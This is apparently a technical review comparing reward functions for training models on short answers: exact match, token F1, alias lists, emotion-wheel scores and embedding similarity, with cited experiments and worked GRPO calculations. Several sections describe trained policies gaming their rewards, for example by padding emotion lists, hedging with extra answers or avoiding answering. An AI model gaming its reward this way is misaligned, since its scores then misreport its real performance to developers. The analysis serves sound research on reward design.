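Xu, Lu and colleagues traced the failure of token F1 to what they call answer avoidance. At some point in training, the policy's score dropped sharply because it had stopped giving answers, while its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed about the same. They argue that because a missing answer earned the same zero as a wrong one, the reward didn't prevent the policy from learning not to answer.

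That argument is incomplete, because exact match also gives zero to a missing answer, and it gives zero to more of the policy's written answers than token F1 does. Token F1 gives some credit to a wrong answer that shares one word with the reference, so the policy has more incentive to answer. The collapse therefore looks like a training instability, and the reward alone does not explain why only one run collapsed.

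To prevent the collapse, they subtracted 0.1 from the reward if the policy had not searched and another 0.1 if it had not answered. With these penalties the collapse disappeared, and token F1 overtook exact match at both sizes. However, the comparison does not include exact match with the same penalties, so the penalties may explain part or all of token F1's advantage.

### What may explain the disagreement

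In both studies, the reward that performed worse was the one under which the policy left more questions unanswered. This was exact match for Jayadas and colleagues and token F1 for Xu, Lu and colleagues. Neither result shows much about which rule is better at recognising a correct answer. Jayadas and colleagues also attribute the contradictory results to whether the policy starts avoiding answers. Their token-F1 reward had no protection against avoidance, yet training did not collapse, and they leave open what triggers it.

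Differences in the tasks probably mattered too. Partial credit is most useful when exact matches are rare. They were rare for a very small model trained only on MuSiQue, whose questions require two to four linked facts. Xu, Lu and colleagues used larger models and included Natural Questions, whose questions mostly require a single fact. Their policies presumably earned the full reward often enough to learn from it.

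The update rule may have added to this. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all earn zero. PPO compares each answer's reward with the reward its second network predicted, so an answer that earns zero still becomes less probable if the prediction was higher. A sparse reward should therefore hurt GRPO more than PPO.

Some of the gaps are also small, and Xu, Lu and colleagues report one result for each reward at each size. The gap between exact match and token F1 was 3.1 points at 7B and 0.9 points at 3B. In the 0.8B study, runs with the same reward and different seeds differed by 3.0 to 5.2 points. A second run could plausibly have reversed the 3B result, though the training curves show the collapse at both sizes.

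An incentive to answer is easy to add and did no clear harm in either study, but it makes the training reward harder to interpret. In the longest runs by Jayadas and colleagues, the policy with the floor reached the highest reward of the three but the lowest peak rate of exact matches, because it received a reward of 0.1 for well-formed wrong answers.

A reward can also give partial credit for finding the right documents. *S³-R1* (2026) averages exact match with the share of the necessary documents that the policy found. A policy that finds every necessary document but fails exact match earns 0.5, whether its answer is wrong or is correct but worded differently from the reference. This reward therefore improves searching but is no better than exact match alone at recognising a paraphrase.

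### When the form changes and the correctness does not

String comparison can mislead a developer even when it is not the reward. *SearchGym* (2026) trains its agents on token F1 but uses an LLM judge to score the benchmarks, so that meaning counts more than rigid matching. The experiment in *SanSi* gives a good reason for this choice.

SanSi is a model that takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option. The researchers used it as the only reward for training a small generator on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The generator wrote eight answers to each question, and the distinct answers became the options. Each answer's reward was the probability that SanSi gave to its option. The reward did not use the reference answer.

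Token F1 did affect the reward, because the program merged two answers into one option if their token F1 was at least 0.8. Adding one word to a two-word answer gives a token F1 of 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.8, so the two forms were merged and earned the same reward. Adding one word to a longer answer gives a score above 0.8, so those forms were merged too. Only a one-word answer stayed separate from its longer form, because adding a word gives a score of 0.67.

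SanSi runs its input through the same layers several times, and the researchers could read its probabilities after one, two, four or eight passes. Its judgments improved with more passes, up to about four. The one-pass reward doubled the length of the generator's answers and cut exact match from 32.5% to 9.6%. Token F1 fell from 39.5 to 29.1, but the share of answers that another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, graded correct barely changed. A developer who watched only exact match would have wrongly concluded that the generator had lost more than two thirds of its ability.

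The eight-pass reward led to the opposite mistake, with exact match missing a real gain of 15 points. The share of answers graded correct rose from 37.0% to 52.1%, while exact match went from 32.5% to 32.2%. After this training, 17.5% of the answers contained the reference plus extra words, up from 2.0%, as in "Dr. Socrates (1935)" for "Dr. Socrates". Claude accepted 95.6% of these. It labelled at most 0.7% of all answers as hedges under any of the rewards, so the generator was not adding words to make a second guess.

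The form of the answers also varied between random seeds much more than their correctness did. Across three seeds with the four-pass reward, the share graded correct stayed between 50.5% and 51.4%, while exact match averaged 29.4% with a standard deviation of 10.7 points.

Containment match would have been a good substitute for Claude's grading here. It scored the one-pass policy at about 38.5%, against Claude's 37.5%, and the four-pass policy at 49.7%, against 51.1%. Training had not rewarded any of these policies for containing the reference, so none had learned to exploit the rule. When Song and colleagues used the same rule as a reward, it produced padded answers.

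### Where string comparison is enough

String comparison works when the question leaves little choice of wording. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends exact match for yes/no questions, multiple choice, and questions whose answer is a short, unambiguous name.

Most quiz questions are of this last kind. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested a 14B model on 529,939 clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and scored its answers with normalised matching that tolerated small differences. In earlier samples, an LLM judge had rechecked the rejected answers and accepted only about 3 to 5% more.

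The same holds to some extent in training. On PopQA, a benchmark whose answers are short names, the 0.8B policies trained on exact match scored 0.342, 0.321 and 0.383 at their best checkpoints, while those trained on token F1 alone scored 0.319, 0.321 and 0.370. The exact-match policies did at least as well on PopQA, although they trailed on the seven benchmarks combined.

A program still has to find the answer before comparing it. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often pattern-matching rules failed to extract an answer from a model's text on multiple-choice tests. On the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, the rules failed on 47.4% of responses from a 3B Llama model and 1.3% of those from a 27B Gemma model. A failed extraction looks the same as a wrong answer, so a developer who uses such rules in a reward should check the extraction separately.

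Sometimes the developer can change the question so that string comparison is adequate. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests models on Australian clinical policy, both from memory and with the relevant clause provided. Its exact-match scoring had marked answers such as "the entire limb" wrong because the stored answer was "entire_limb". In September 2026 its developers gave some questions a list of options to choose from. The number of cases in which a model failed both with and without the clause then fell from 168 to 77.

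Options also help a model that doesn't know the answer. After one question was converted to multiple choice, the share of models that answered it correctly from memory rose from 0% to 96%. The models may have already known the answer but worded it differently, or the options may have revealed it. For the bird photograph, offering four species names would make exact match a sound reward, but the policy would practise choosing between names rather than recalling them.

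## Can a list of accepted synonyms solve the problem?

Exact match rejects "Vermivora chrysoptera" because the data holds only one name for the golden-winged warbler. The obvious repair is to store the other names as well. With an alias set, an answer earns its best score against any of the stored wordings:

reward = max over a in A of match(answer, a)

Here A is the alias set and match is a string comparison, usually exact match. Whoever writes the list makes all the judgments about meaning before training starts.

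Suppose the set for the bird photograph holds "golden-winged warbler" and "Vermivora chrysoptera". The six answers then score as follows.

| Answer | Exact match, one reference | Exact match, alias set | Token F1, alias set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Golden-winged Warbler." | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "Vermivora chrysoptera" | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| "warbler" | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| "bird" | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| "blue-winged warbler" | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
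| "golden-winged warbler or blue-winged warbler" | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

Under exact match, the list makes the scientific name count as correct and doesn't change the other five scores. If the six answers form one GRPO group, the scientific name's advantage rises from −0.45 to +1.41. Token F1 still gives the wrong species half marks. Because the formula takes a maximum, adding a name to the list can raise an answer's score but never lower it. Any wrong entry could therefore cause a wrong answer to be accepted.

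### Where the lists come from

Knowledge bases such as Wikidata store alternative names for people, places and organisations. WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, groups common words into sets of synonyms, with a separate set for each sense of a word. In medicine, the Unified Medical Language System gives "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" the same identifier. Where no such resource exists, developers can ask a language model to write the list.

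In *What's in a Name?*, Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021) took aliases from Freebase, a knowledge base that Google closed in 2016. For the answer "Sun Life Stadium", Freebase listed five other names for the building, including "Joe Robbie Stadium" and "Land Shark Stadium". Freebase or Wikipedia had aliases for 88% of the answers in the quiz collection TriviaQA, 72% in Natural Questions and only 32% in SQuAD, where fewer answers are names.

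### Aliases in grading and in training

Si and colleagues tested the alias lists on a system that picks its answers from retrieved Wikipedia passages. They used the aliases in grading only, in training only, and in both. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched exactly, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, original answers | Ordinary training, alias sets | Alias training, original answers | Alias training, alias sets |
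|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 34.9 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 37.2 |
| TriviaQA | 49.9 | 54.7 | 50.0 | 55.9 |
| SQuAD | 18.9 | 19.6 | 18.3 | 18.9 |

Grading with aliases raised measured accuracy on all three datasets, by 0.7 to 4.8 points. The model had not changed, so the gains came from correct answers that exact match had rejected. The researchers read 50 newly accepted answers from each dataset and found at most one per dataset that was clearly wrong. The size of the gain depended on the alias list. In a separate comparison on TriviaQA, aliases from Wikipedia added 4.8 points, while aliases from Freebase added 2.4.

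Training with aliases had mixed results. In this supervised training, a program searches the retrieved passages for the answer, and the model learns from those that contain it. When aliases are included, a passage counts if it contains any accepted name for the answer. Scored against the original answers, the model gained 0.9 points on Natural Questions, changed little on TriviaQA and lost 0.6 points on SQuAD.

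The researchers then read 50 of the newly admitted passages from each dataset. One was wrong for Natural Questions, six for TriviaQA and 16 for SQuAD. SQuAD's aliases were almost always right in grading but wrong about a third of the time in training. This is probably because an alias counts in grading only when a model gives it as an answer, which filters out most bad entries, whereas in training any passage containing the string counted. Reinforcement learning starts out like grading, because the policy's outputs are attempts to answer the question, but the updates then favour whatever the list accepts, including wrong answers.

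### Grouping emotions on a wheel

The most developed use of synonym lists as a reinforcement-learning reward is in emotion recognition. The policy receives a short video clip with sound and subtitles and outputs all the emotion words it predicts for the clip. In *OV-MER*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this task with 236 labels, and most clips have two to four. They needed a rule for grouping words because "joyful" and "happy" should count as the same answer.

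They first had GPT-3.5 group the labels by meaning. This was costly, and nobody could reproduce the scores once OpenAI retired that version of the model. As a replacement they built fixed tables around emotion wheels, which are diagrams that psychologists use to arrange emotions, with a few core emotions at the centre and finer ones further out. The tables reduce each word in three steps:

1. Word forms: "happier" and "happiness" become "happy". A language model lists the forms of each base word, and the researchers merge the lists from repeated requests.
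2. Synonyms: "joyful" also becomes "happy", from a list made in the same way.
3. The wheel: each outer emotion becomes the core emotion it belongs to. Since psychologists do not agree on one wheel, the researchers use five and average the results.

After these steps, the reference labels form a set of groups Y and the policy's labels form a set of groups Ŷ. For each wheel, the score is

precision = |Y ∩ Ŷ| / |Ŷ|
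recall = |Y ∩ Ŷ| / |Y|
set-level F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where the bars count the groups in a set. Suppose the reference is "joyful, nervous" and the policy writes "happiness, cheerful, angry". If a wheel places "nervous" under fear, the reference becomes {happy, fear} and the answer becomes {happy, anger}. One group out of two is right, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. "Happiness" and "cheerful" have merged into one group, so the second of them neither helps nor hurts.

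### What the wheel reward taught

The same group used this score as a reward in two papers that share most of their experiments, *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Table lookups and counts have no gradient, so ordinary supervised training cannot optimise the score directly, but GRPO can because it requires only the final value.

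The policy first learned the task from about 31,000 labelled clips, then trained with GRPO on another 1,000. On a test set of 532 clips, it scored 68.39, compared with 62.52 for the group's earlier model, AffectGPT. AffectGPT scored only 62.84 after supervised training on the same two datasets, so the extra data doesn't explain the gain. Reinforcement learning on just ten clips improved the score somewhat, and the score was still rising at 1,000 clips. Groups of four answers worked about as well as larger groups.

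How much the wheel reward contributed depended on what surrounded it. Lian and colleagues report these scores:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning (AffectGPT) | 62.52 |
| Reasoning first, wheel reward | 63.35 |
| Reasoning first, format reward | 59.22 |
| Reasoning first, wheel and format rewards | 66.49 |
| Reasoning first, all five rewards | 59.53 |
| Labels only, wheel reward | 68.39 |

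The format reward is given for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The other three rewards depend on whether the emotion words in the reasoning agree with the answer, whether they match the reference labels, and whether another model rates the reasoning as fitting the video. Adding all of them lowered the score below the starting point, which the researchers attribute to interference between objectives. However, the starting point isn't an exact control, because AffectGPT writes labels without reasoning. Some of the deficit in the middle rows could come from the reasoning, which the policy had learned from noisy descriptions.

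The policy was trained on the same formula used to compute the test score, so a policy that exploited the formula would also score better on the test. Results on other datasets offer some reassurance. When a version of the policy was trained with a length penalty, its average score rose from 68.4 to 78.9 on four sets of basic-emotion clips but fell from 84.2 to 83.0 on four sentiment benchmarks, where the task is to tell positive from negative. Lian and colleagues attribute part of that decline to the policy naming subtle emotions when "positive" would have been enough.

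### Where a list goes wrong

The most common fault is a missing alias. In *CFMatch*, Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024) examined 250 selected comparisons between answers and references, and in about 90% the answer was correct but absent from the reference set. They chose the examples, so this is not an error rate. Longer lists would help only with some missing answers. Other examples in the paper include "Mt. Everest" for "Mount Everest", which a list could cover, and "more blue ice" for "more", which depends on the question and which nobody would list in advance. In training, a correct answer that uses a missing alias is rejected every time the question recurs, so the policy drifts towards the listed names.

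A list can also match the right string in the wrong sense. Si and colleagues found that, for a question whose answer was "3", the alias "III" let in a training passage about "the APG III system", a scheme for classifying plants. The emotion tables have a similar weakness in principle, since they look up each word without its context. "Mad" gets the same group whether it means angry or insane in the policy's answer. The AffectGPT papers do not measure how often this matters.

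Another fault appeared in ten of the 16 bad SQuAD passages, where the question asked for one particular name. One question asked for the nickname of Everton football club, and the correct answer was "the people's club". The alias list treated this as a name for the club, so it also accepted "Everton F. C." If the reward were based on such a list, a policy could earn full marks by copying the subject of the question. Si and colleagues found the bad entries but did not train a policy against them, so this consequence follows from the formula rather than from an experiment.

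Lists also go out of date. Sun Life Stadium became Hard Rock Stadium in 2016, the year Freebase closed, and the new name is not among the five aliases. A reward built on that list would reject the current name and accept six former ones, counting "Sun Life Stadium" itself. None of these studies measured how outdated lists affect training. Freezing the emotion tables made Lian and colleagues' scores reproducible, but it also preserved any gaps in the tables.

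Merging can also go too far. In *OV-MER*, Lian and colleagues scored the same outputs at several levels of merging. The audio model Qwen-Audio scored 20.5 when the tables merged only word forms and 23.4 when they also merged synonyms. On one of the emotion wheels, merging labels into the middle ring gave it 26.6, and merging them into the core emotions gave it 43.9. So most of the rise came from treating different emotions with the same core as equal, not from recognising synonyms. Merging into the middle ring ranked 12 models more like GPT-3.5's grouping did (a correlation of 0.94) than merging into the core did (0.91). But GPT-3.5's grouping also scored generously, giving Qwen-Audio 38.1.

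The AffectGPT reward uses the core emotions. If a wheel puts both "annoyed" and "furious" under anger, the two words earn the same reward on that wheel, so that reward does not steer GRPO toward the accurate one. Open vocabulary was meant to capture such differences. Neither AffectGPT paper reports whether the policy's labels became blander, so the loss of detail is only predicted from the formula. If the same rule merged every warbler species into "warbler", the answer "blue-winged warbler" would earn full marks for any warbler.

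### Naming many labels in the hope that one is right

Lian and colleagues found that the trained policy hacked the reward by writing long lists of emotion words, many of them redundant. They explain that synonyms are merged before scoring, so adding them carries no penalty, while each extra word might match something in the reference.

The formula shows when an extra guess pays. Suppose the policy's labels fall into n groups, the reference has m, and h of them match. Set-level F1 simplifies to 2h/(n + m). Adding a word from a new group that has probability q of being right changes the expected score to 2(h + q)/(n + m + 1), which is higher whenever

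q > h/(n + m), or half the current score

At a score of 0.68, adding a guess from a new group raises the expected score if the guess has a better than 34% chance of being right. Adding a word from a group already on the list carries no penalty, however unlikely the word is to be right. Set precision therefore limits guessing but doesn't prevent it. On a wheel with six core emotions, a policy that names all six without watching the video would score 2 × 2/(6 + 2) = 0.5 when the reference covers two of them, and 0.67 when it covers three.

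To shorten the lists, Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a penalty whenever the policy wrote more words than the reference contained. They tried three penalties, which multiply the reward by 0.25, 0.50 and 0.61 when the reference has three labels and the policy predicts six.

| Penalty, for w words written and r reference labels | Score, one run | Mean of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.39 | not reported |
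| 1/(w − r + 1) | 67.60 | 67.74 |
| r/w | 67.79 | 68.05 |
| log r / log w | 68.05 | 68.00 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong answers, and the score fell by less than a point, so padding can explain little of the gain over AffectGPT. The researchers prefer the last two because the strictest one made the reward deteriorate in training. With the logarithmic version, however, if the reference has only one label, log r is zero, and any answer of two or more words gets zero reward, however good it is.

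The penalties count words before the tables merge synonyms. If the reference is "happy", the answer "happy, joyful" counts as two words, so the r/w penalty halves its reward even though both words are right. Penalizing answers by word count discourages padding, but it also lowers the reward for harmless synonyms.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) made that choice deliberately in *A²SEARCH*, for search agents answering factual questions. Some questions have several correct answers that are not aliases of each other. For example, one asks who owns a singer's record label, but the singer has recorded for two labels with different owners. To find such cases, the researchers collected about four million attempts at 49,938 questions from five search agents. Four language models checked whether the retrieved evidence supported each answer that differed from the reference, and the researchers kept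 the answers that at least three models approved. When people checked 100 of these verdicts, they agreed with 96. One of the four models then merged equivalent wordings, such as "five" and "5", into alias sets. In the end, 19% of all the questions and 27.6% of those from MuSiQue had more than one accepted answer.

Their reward applies F1 to whole answers. Precision is the number of reference answers matched divided by the number of answers given, and recall is the number matched divided by the number of references. Zhang and colleagues note that two synonyms for one reference count as one match out of two answers, for a precision of 50%. If that is the only reference, F1 is 0.67, the same as for one right answer and one wrong one. A policy that writes "golden-winged warbler" and "Vermivora chrysoptera" as separate answers earns no more than one that guesses two species and gets one right.

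An answer in the wrong format earns 0, and a well-formed answer with no match earns 0.1. Otherwise the reward is

reward = 1 − α(1 − F1)

where α sets how much imperfect F1 costs. At α = 0.2, the policy soon began listing many answers. At 0.8 it settled on about one per question, and at 0.4, the value the researchers adopted, it gave a moderate number.

A short calculation accounts for this pattern. Take a question with one reference, and let the policy's two best candidates have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of matching it. Giving both earns 1 − α/3 if either is right, and giving the likelier one earns 1 if it is right. Allowing for the 0.1 that a miss still earns, listing both pays when

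p₂/p₁ > (α/3) / (0.9 − α/3)

At α = 0.2, a second answer is worth adding if it is at least 8% as likely as the first. The threshold rises to 17% at α = 0.4 and 42% at α = 0.8.

On four benchmarks of questions that need several facts, the 7B policy averaged 48.4 on answer-level F1, against 44.4 for a policy trained on the same questions with single references. An LLM judge scored them at 62.7 and 57.5, so the advantage does not depend on exact wording. Some of the advantage may come from extra guesses, though. The 7B policy gave more than one answer to 47% of MuSiQue's test questions, while a rough check by Zhang and colleagues found valid alternatives for 19.7%. On the six other benchmarks for which they report both figures, the policy gave more than one answer between 1.7 and 2.5 times as often as the check found alternatives. The check could find only alternatives that older search agents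 had already produced, so it probably missed some. But a threshold of 17% still allows a lot of hedging, and the reward cannot distinguish a policy that has found two correct answers from one that is uncertain which of two is correct.

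## Is embedding similarity a reliable reward for short answers?

Embedding similarity doesn't need a list of accepted answers, so it can credit a wording that nobody foresaw, whereas an alias set recognises only the names stored in it. But texts about related things also have similar vectors, and grading a short label usually depends on telling whether it means the same thing as the correct answer or only something related.

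### Turning two texts into a score

An encoder is a language model that reads a text and outputs a vector (a list of several hundred numbers) for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Each vector also reflects the surrounding words. A sentence embedding combines these vectors into one for the whole text, often by averaging them. If two texts have embeddings u and v, their cosine similarity is

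cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

where u · v multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and |u| is the length of u. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

BERTScore, a metric from 2019, compares the texts token by token instead. Let the answer's token vectors be x₁ to xₙ and the reference's be y₁ to yₘ, all scaled to length 1. Each token looks for its closest counterpart on the other side:

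precision = average over i of (max over j of xᵢ · yⱼ)
recall = average over j of (max over i of xᵢ · yⱼ)
BERTScore F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This works like token F1, except that a word with no exact match is scored by its similarity to the closest word in the other text instead of getting zero. Like the string rules, neither formula uses the question.

### When the wrong answer is closer

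Developers commonly train sentence encoders to place texts with the same meaning close together and far from the other texts in the batch. Most of those other texts are about unrelated topics, so the encoder gets much more practice at telling a warbler from a kidney than at telling two species of warbler apart. Antonyms and numbers are also hard to distinguish, because "increased" and "decreased", or "5 mg" and "50 mg", occur in nearly identical sentences.

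BERTScore can also score a wrong answer that shares most of the reference's words above a correct answer that shares none. Suppose all but one of an answer's n words match the reference perfectly, and the other has similarity c to the word it replaced. Then precision, recall and F1 are all 1 − (1 − c)/n. Take the reference "golden winged warbler". If "blue" and "golden" had a similarity of 0.7 (an invented figure), the wrong answer "blue winged warbler" would score 0.90. The correct scientific name, "Vermivora chrysoptera", shares no words with the reference, so it could beat that only if its tokens and the reference's matched each other at about 0.90 on average.

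The next table shows a similarity reward for each of the six answers to the bird photograph. The similarities are invented to show the pattern, and the advantages are calculated from them with GRPO's formula.

| Answer | Invented similarity | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "Golden-winged Warbler." | 1.00 | +1.20 |
| "Vermivora chrysoptera" | 0.70 | −0.90 |
| "warbler" | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| "bird" | 0.60 | −1.60 |
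| "blue-winged warbler" | 0.92 | +0.64 |
| "golden-winged warbler or blue-winged warbler" | 0.95 | +0.85 |

With these values, the update reinforces the wrong species and penalises a correct name.

Real scores show the same kind of error. Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, trained language models that compress what they have read into a fixed-size memory. The model continued a text by five tokens, and the reward was the average cosine between its own internal vectors for the predicted and the true tokens, position by position. The paper lists some of these rewards:

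| True continuation | Predicted continuation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "loved every minute of it" | "enjoyed every minute of it" | 0.961 |
| "loved every minute of it" | "would not recommend it at" | 0.463 |
| "screen washer fluid are" | "screen washer software are" | 0.922 |
| "screen washer fluid are" | "screen washer fluids" | 0.824 |
| "very laid back lodge" | "great place to stay" | 0.535 |
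| "very laid back lodge" | "perfect hill" | 0.508 |

The first pair shows the intended use of a similarity reward. But "software" scored higher than "fluids", although only "fluids" names the right thing, and a sensible remark about a lodge scored only slightly higher than "perfect hill". The position-by-position comparison probably explains part of this, because "fluids" also lost the verb at the end. A sentence embedding would not have that particular fault.

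The models learned despite such errors. Hwang and colleagues compared the cosine reward with a stricter one, the share of positions where the predicted token exactly matched the true one. The scores are averages over 12 tasks with long inputs.

| Model | Stage of training | Identical tokens | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaCT, 760 million parameters | continued pretraining | 16.6 | 16.9 |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | continued pretraining | 16.5 | 17.0 |
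| LaCT, 760 million parameters | on the test prompt itself | 18.0 | 17.5 |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion parameters | on the test prompt itself | 17.9 | 17.6 |

Cosine similarity was slightly better when the model was learning from general text, while token matching was slightly better when it had to memorise a particular prompt, where exact wording matters more. The largest gap in either direction was half a point. LaCT scored 13.1 before this training, and continued pretraining raised its score by 3.8 points with the cosine reward and by 3.5 with strict token matching alone.

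### Setting a cut-off

Even unrelated texts usually have a similarity well above zero, and a common remedy is to subtract a baseline. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, did this when they taught a 4B model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. If s is the cosine similarity between the output and the reference, the reward is

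R = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if s > τ

They set the cut-off τ at the minimum quality that the model had reached after a short round of supervised training, but do not give its value. If τ were 0.56, the average similarity of the model's translations at that point, an output with s = 0.60 would get a reward of 0.04/0.44 = 0.09, and one with s = 0.90 would get 0.34/0.44 = 0.77. The second output would then have 8.5 times the reward of the first for 1.5 times the similarity.

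GRPO's normalization removes most of the apparent gain from this rescaling. If every output in a group is above the cut-off τ, the formula only shifts and stretches the rewards. GRPO cancels the shift by subtracting the group mean and the stretch by dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as with the raw cosine. The rescaling matters only when some outputs fall below τ, or when the developer adds another reward whose scale stays fixed.

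Zhang, Liu and colleagues added a script check because their encoder handles both languages, so an output that mixed Tibetan with Chinese could still get a high similarity score. The total reward was 1.5R, where R is the similarity, plus 1 if the output was entirely in the right script. They call the script check a hard constraint, but it only adds to the reward, so a mixed-language output with perfect similarity gets 1.5, the same as an output in the right script with R = 1/3.

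Training with this reward raised the similarity of the translations from 0.56 to 0.72, and BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, from 0.395 to 0.452. Ordinary supervised training on the same data, which teaches the model to copy the references, did better on both, with 0.83 and 0.601. GPT-5.2 compared the two models' translations without seeing the references, and rated the supervised model's better 59.2% of the time and the other model's better 33.5% of the time.

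The model trained on similarity did better in two comparisons. On headlines, where many wordings are good, GPT-5.2 preferred that model's output by 51.2% to 35.1%, although its headlines shared fewer words with the references. It also forgot less after the translation training, scoring 47.0 on a test of Chinese reading comprehension, against 41.8 for the supervised model. The reward may not be the reason it forgot less, because the supervised model trained for three epochs at 40 times the learning rate, and smaller updates alone could have preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

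Zhang, Liu and colleagues also compared different rewards while keeping the rest of the training fixed. With the script check in place, the embedding reward led to a final similarity of 0.716, compared with 0.638 for BLEU and 0.618 for the two combined. The similarity measure favours the embedding reward, which resembles it, but adding word overlap to that reward still made the result worse. Medical researchers have mostly built rewards that combine embedding similarity with word overlap.

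### Crowded scores

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Reinforcement for Open-ended Medical Reasoning via Semantic-Guided Reward Collapse Mitigation*, trained a 3B model to answer questions about medical scans and tissue slides, and recorded the similarity rewards during training. BERTScore averaged 0.986 and cosine similarity 0.903. The paper gives their variances as 0.029 and 0.045, but these must be standard deviations, because a score between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.986 cannot have a variance above 0.014. Most answers therefore received nearly the same score.

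Answers could get a high BERTScore while sharing few words with the references. On one set of pathology questions, LLaVA-Med, a medical model that Liu and colleagues tested without further training, had a BERTScore of 85.7 but scored only 2.4 out of 100 on BLEU-1, which measures word overlap. Some of those answers may have been correct but long. Even so, a scale that starts in the eighties leaves little room to separate good answers from bad ones.

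The effect of crowded scores on training depends on whether similarity is the only reward. If it is, and five answers score 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, GRPO gives them advantages of −1.41, −0.71, 0, +0.71 and +1.41, the same as it would give to scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the small gaps reflect an article or a word ending rather than meaning, GRPO reinforces those differences as strongly as it would differences in meaning.

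In a mixture the opposite happens. Liu and colleagues show that when the reward is a weighted sum of components, the advantage can be written as

A = sum over k of (wₖ σₖ / σ) × zₖ

where wₖ is the weight of component k, σₖ its standard deviation within the group, σ that of the total, and zₖ the component's own standardised score. A component that barely varies has a small σₖ, so it hardly affects the update, whatever weight the developer gave it. In their runs, similarity and word overlap had equal weights of 0.4, but similarity's share of the signal fell to about a fifth.

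ARMed spreads out similarity scores that are crowded together. It keeps a threshold T near the median of recent scores, computes (s − T)/(1 − T) for each score s, limits the result to between −1 and 1, and passes it through an S-shaped curve that is steeper above the threshold than below. If T is 0.98, a score of 0.97 becomes 0.12 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.99. This raised the standard deviation of BERTScore from 0.029 to 0.104 and that of cosine similarity from 0.045 to 0.112, and similarity then contributed about as much as word overlap.

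The curve never reverses the order of two answers. If "blue-winged warbler" scored above "Vermivora chrysoptera" before, it still does (unless both scores fall so low that they tie), and the gap may be much wider. ARMed therefore amplifies the encoder's mistakes along with its correct distinctions.

It is hard to tell how much ARMed helped, because most of the reported measures are the same word-overlap and similarity scores used as rewards. Two multiple-choice tests of 2,000 questions each avoid this problem. Liu and colleagues also tried two versions of the training data, one with the original questions and one in which a language model had rewritten each question to ask for what its reference answer said.

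| Training questions | Similarity reward | PMC-VQA | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (untrained model) | none | 45.7% | 11.6% |
| original | plain | 39.6% | 18.0% |
| original | ARMed | 46.7% | 19.3% |
| rewritten | none, word overlap only | 46.4% | 19.9% |
| rewritten | plain | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| rewritten | ARMed | 47.3% | 20.9% |

ARMed prevented a loss of six points on PMC-VQA with the original questions, but made no clear difference with the rewritten ones, where sampling error is about one point. Cleaner questions helped the plain reward more than ARMed did. Oddly, on the rewritten questions, giving similarity more influence lowered the answers' cosine similarity but raised their word overlap (ROUGE-1) on all four open-ended test sets, which suggests that the mechanism isn't fully understood either.

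### Mixing similarity with shared words

Rewriting fixed a mismatch in specificity. *Improving Medical Reasoning with Curriculum-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Rui, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used the same fix earlier, gives the example of "How was the image taken?", whose reference might be "CT" or "axial". No matcher can make up for a question that doesn't specify which kind of answer is expected.

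Their references average about five tokens, and they rewarded answers with a blend of word overlap and BERTScore. Other medical studies chose different proportions. *RARL* (2025) scores open-ended answers with BERTScore alone, and *Breaking Failure Cascades* (Jung, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) weights word overlap and BERTScore equally. The table leaves out rewards for format, length and reasoning. Its last two columns are calculated from the weights, with "golden winged warbler" as the reference and each hyphen treated as a space.

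| Study | Weight on shared words | Weight on similarity | Most that "Vermivora chrysoptera" can earn | What "blue winged warbler" earns from shared words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RARL* | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Rui and colleagues | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Jung and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Liu and colleagues, plain version | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Even an encoder that recognised every alias perfectly would not fix these rewards. With the weights of Rui and colleagues, the wrong species scores higher than the scientific name however good the encoder is. With equal weights, it does so whenever its similarity exceeds one third, and similarities are rarely lower than that.

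Jung and colleagues also use the blend to decide whether an answer is right. Their cut-off is 0.6, halfway between the average scores of answers that an LLM judge had marked correct and incorrect. "Heart attack" shares no words with "myocardial infarction", so it scores at most 0.5 and always counts as wrong. "Left kidney" gets 0.25 for sharing one of two words with "right kidney", so it counts as right if its BERTScore is above 0.70. LLaVA-Med's answers averaged a higher BERTScore than that with almost no shared words.

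In that study, GRPO raised the average accuracy of four models by 1.9 to 2.8 points across eight medical benchmarks, as graded by GPT-5-mini. But the reward also included GPT-5-mini's rating of each reasoning step, which seems to have mattered more than the similarity. When Jung and colleagues kept the answer reward but replaced GPT-5-mini with a weaker judge that had no access to the images, one model gained 0.3 points instead of 2.7, and another lost 3.2 instead of gaining 1.9.

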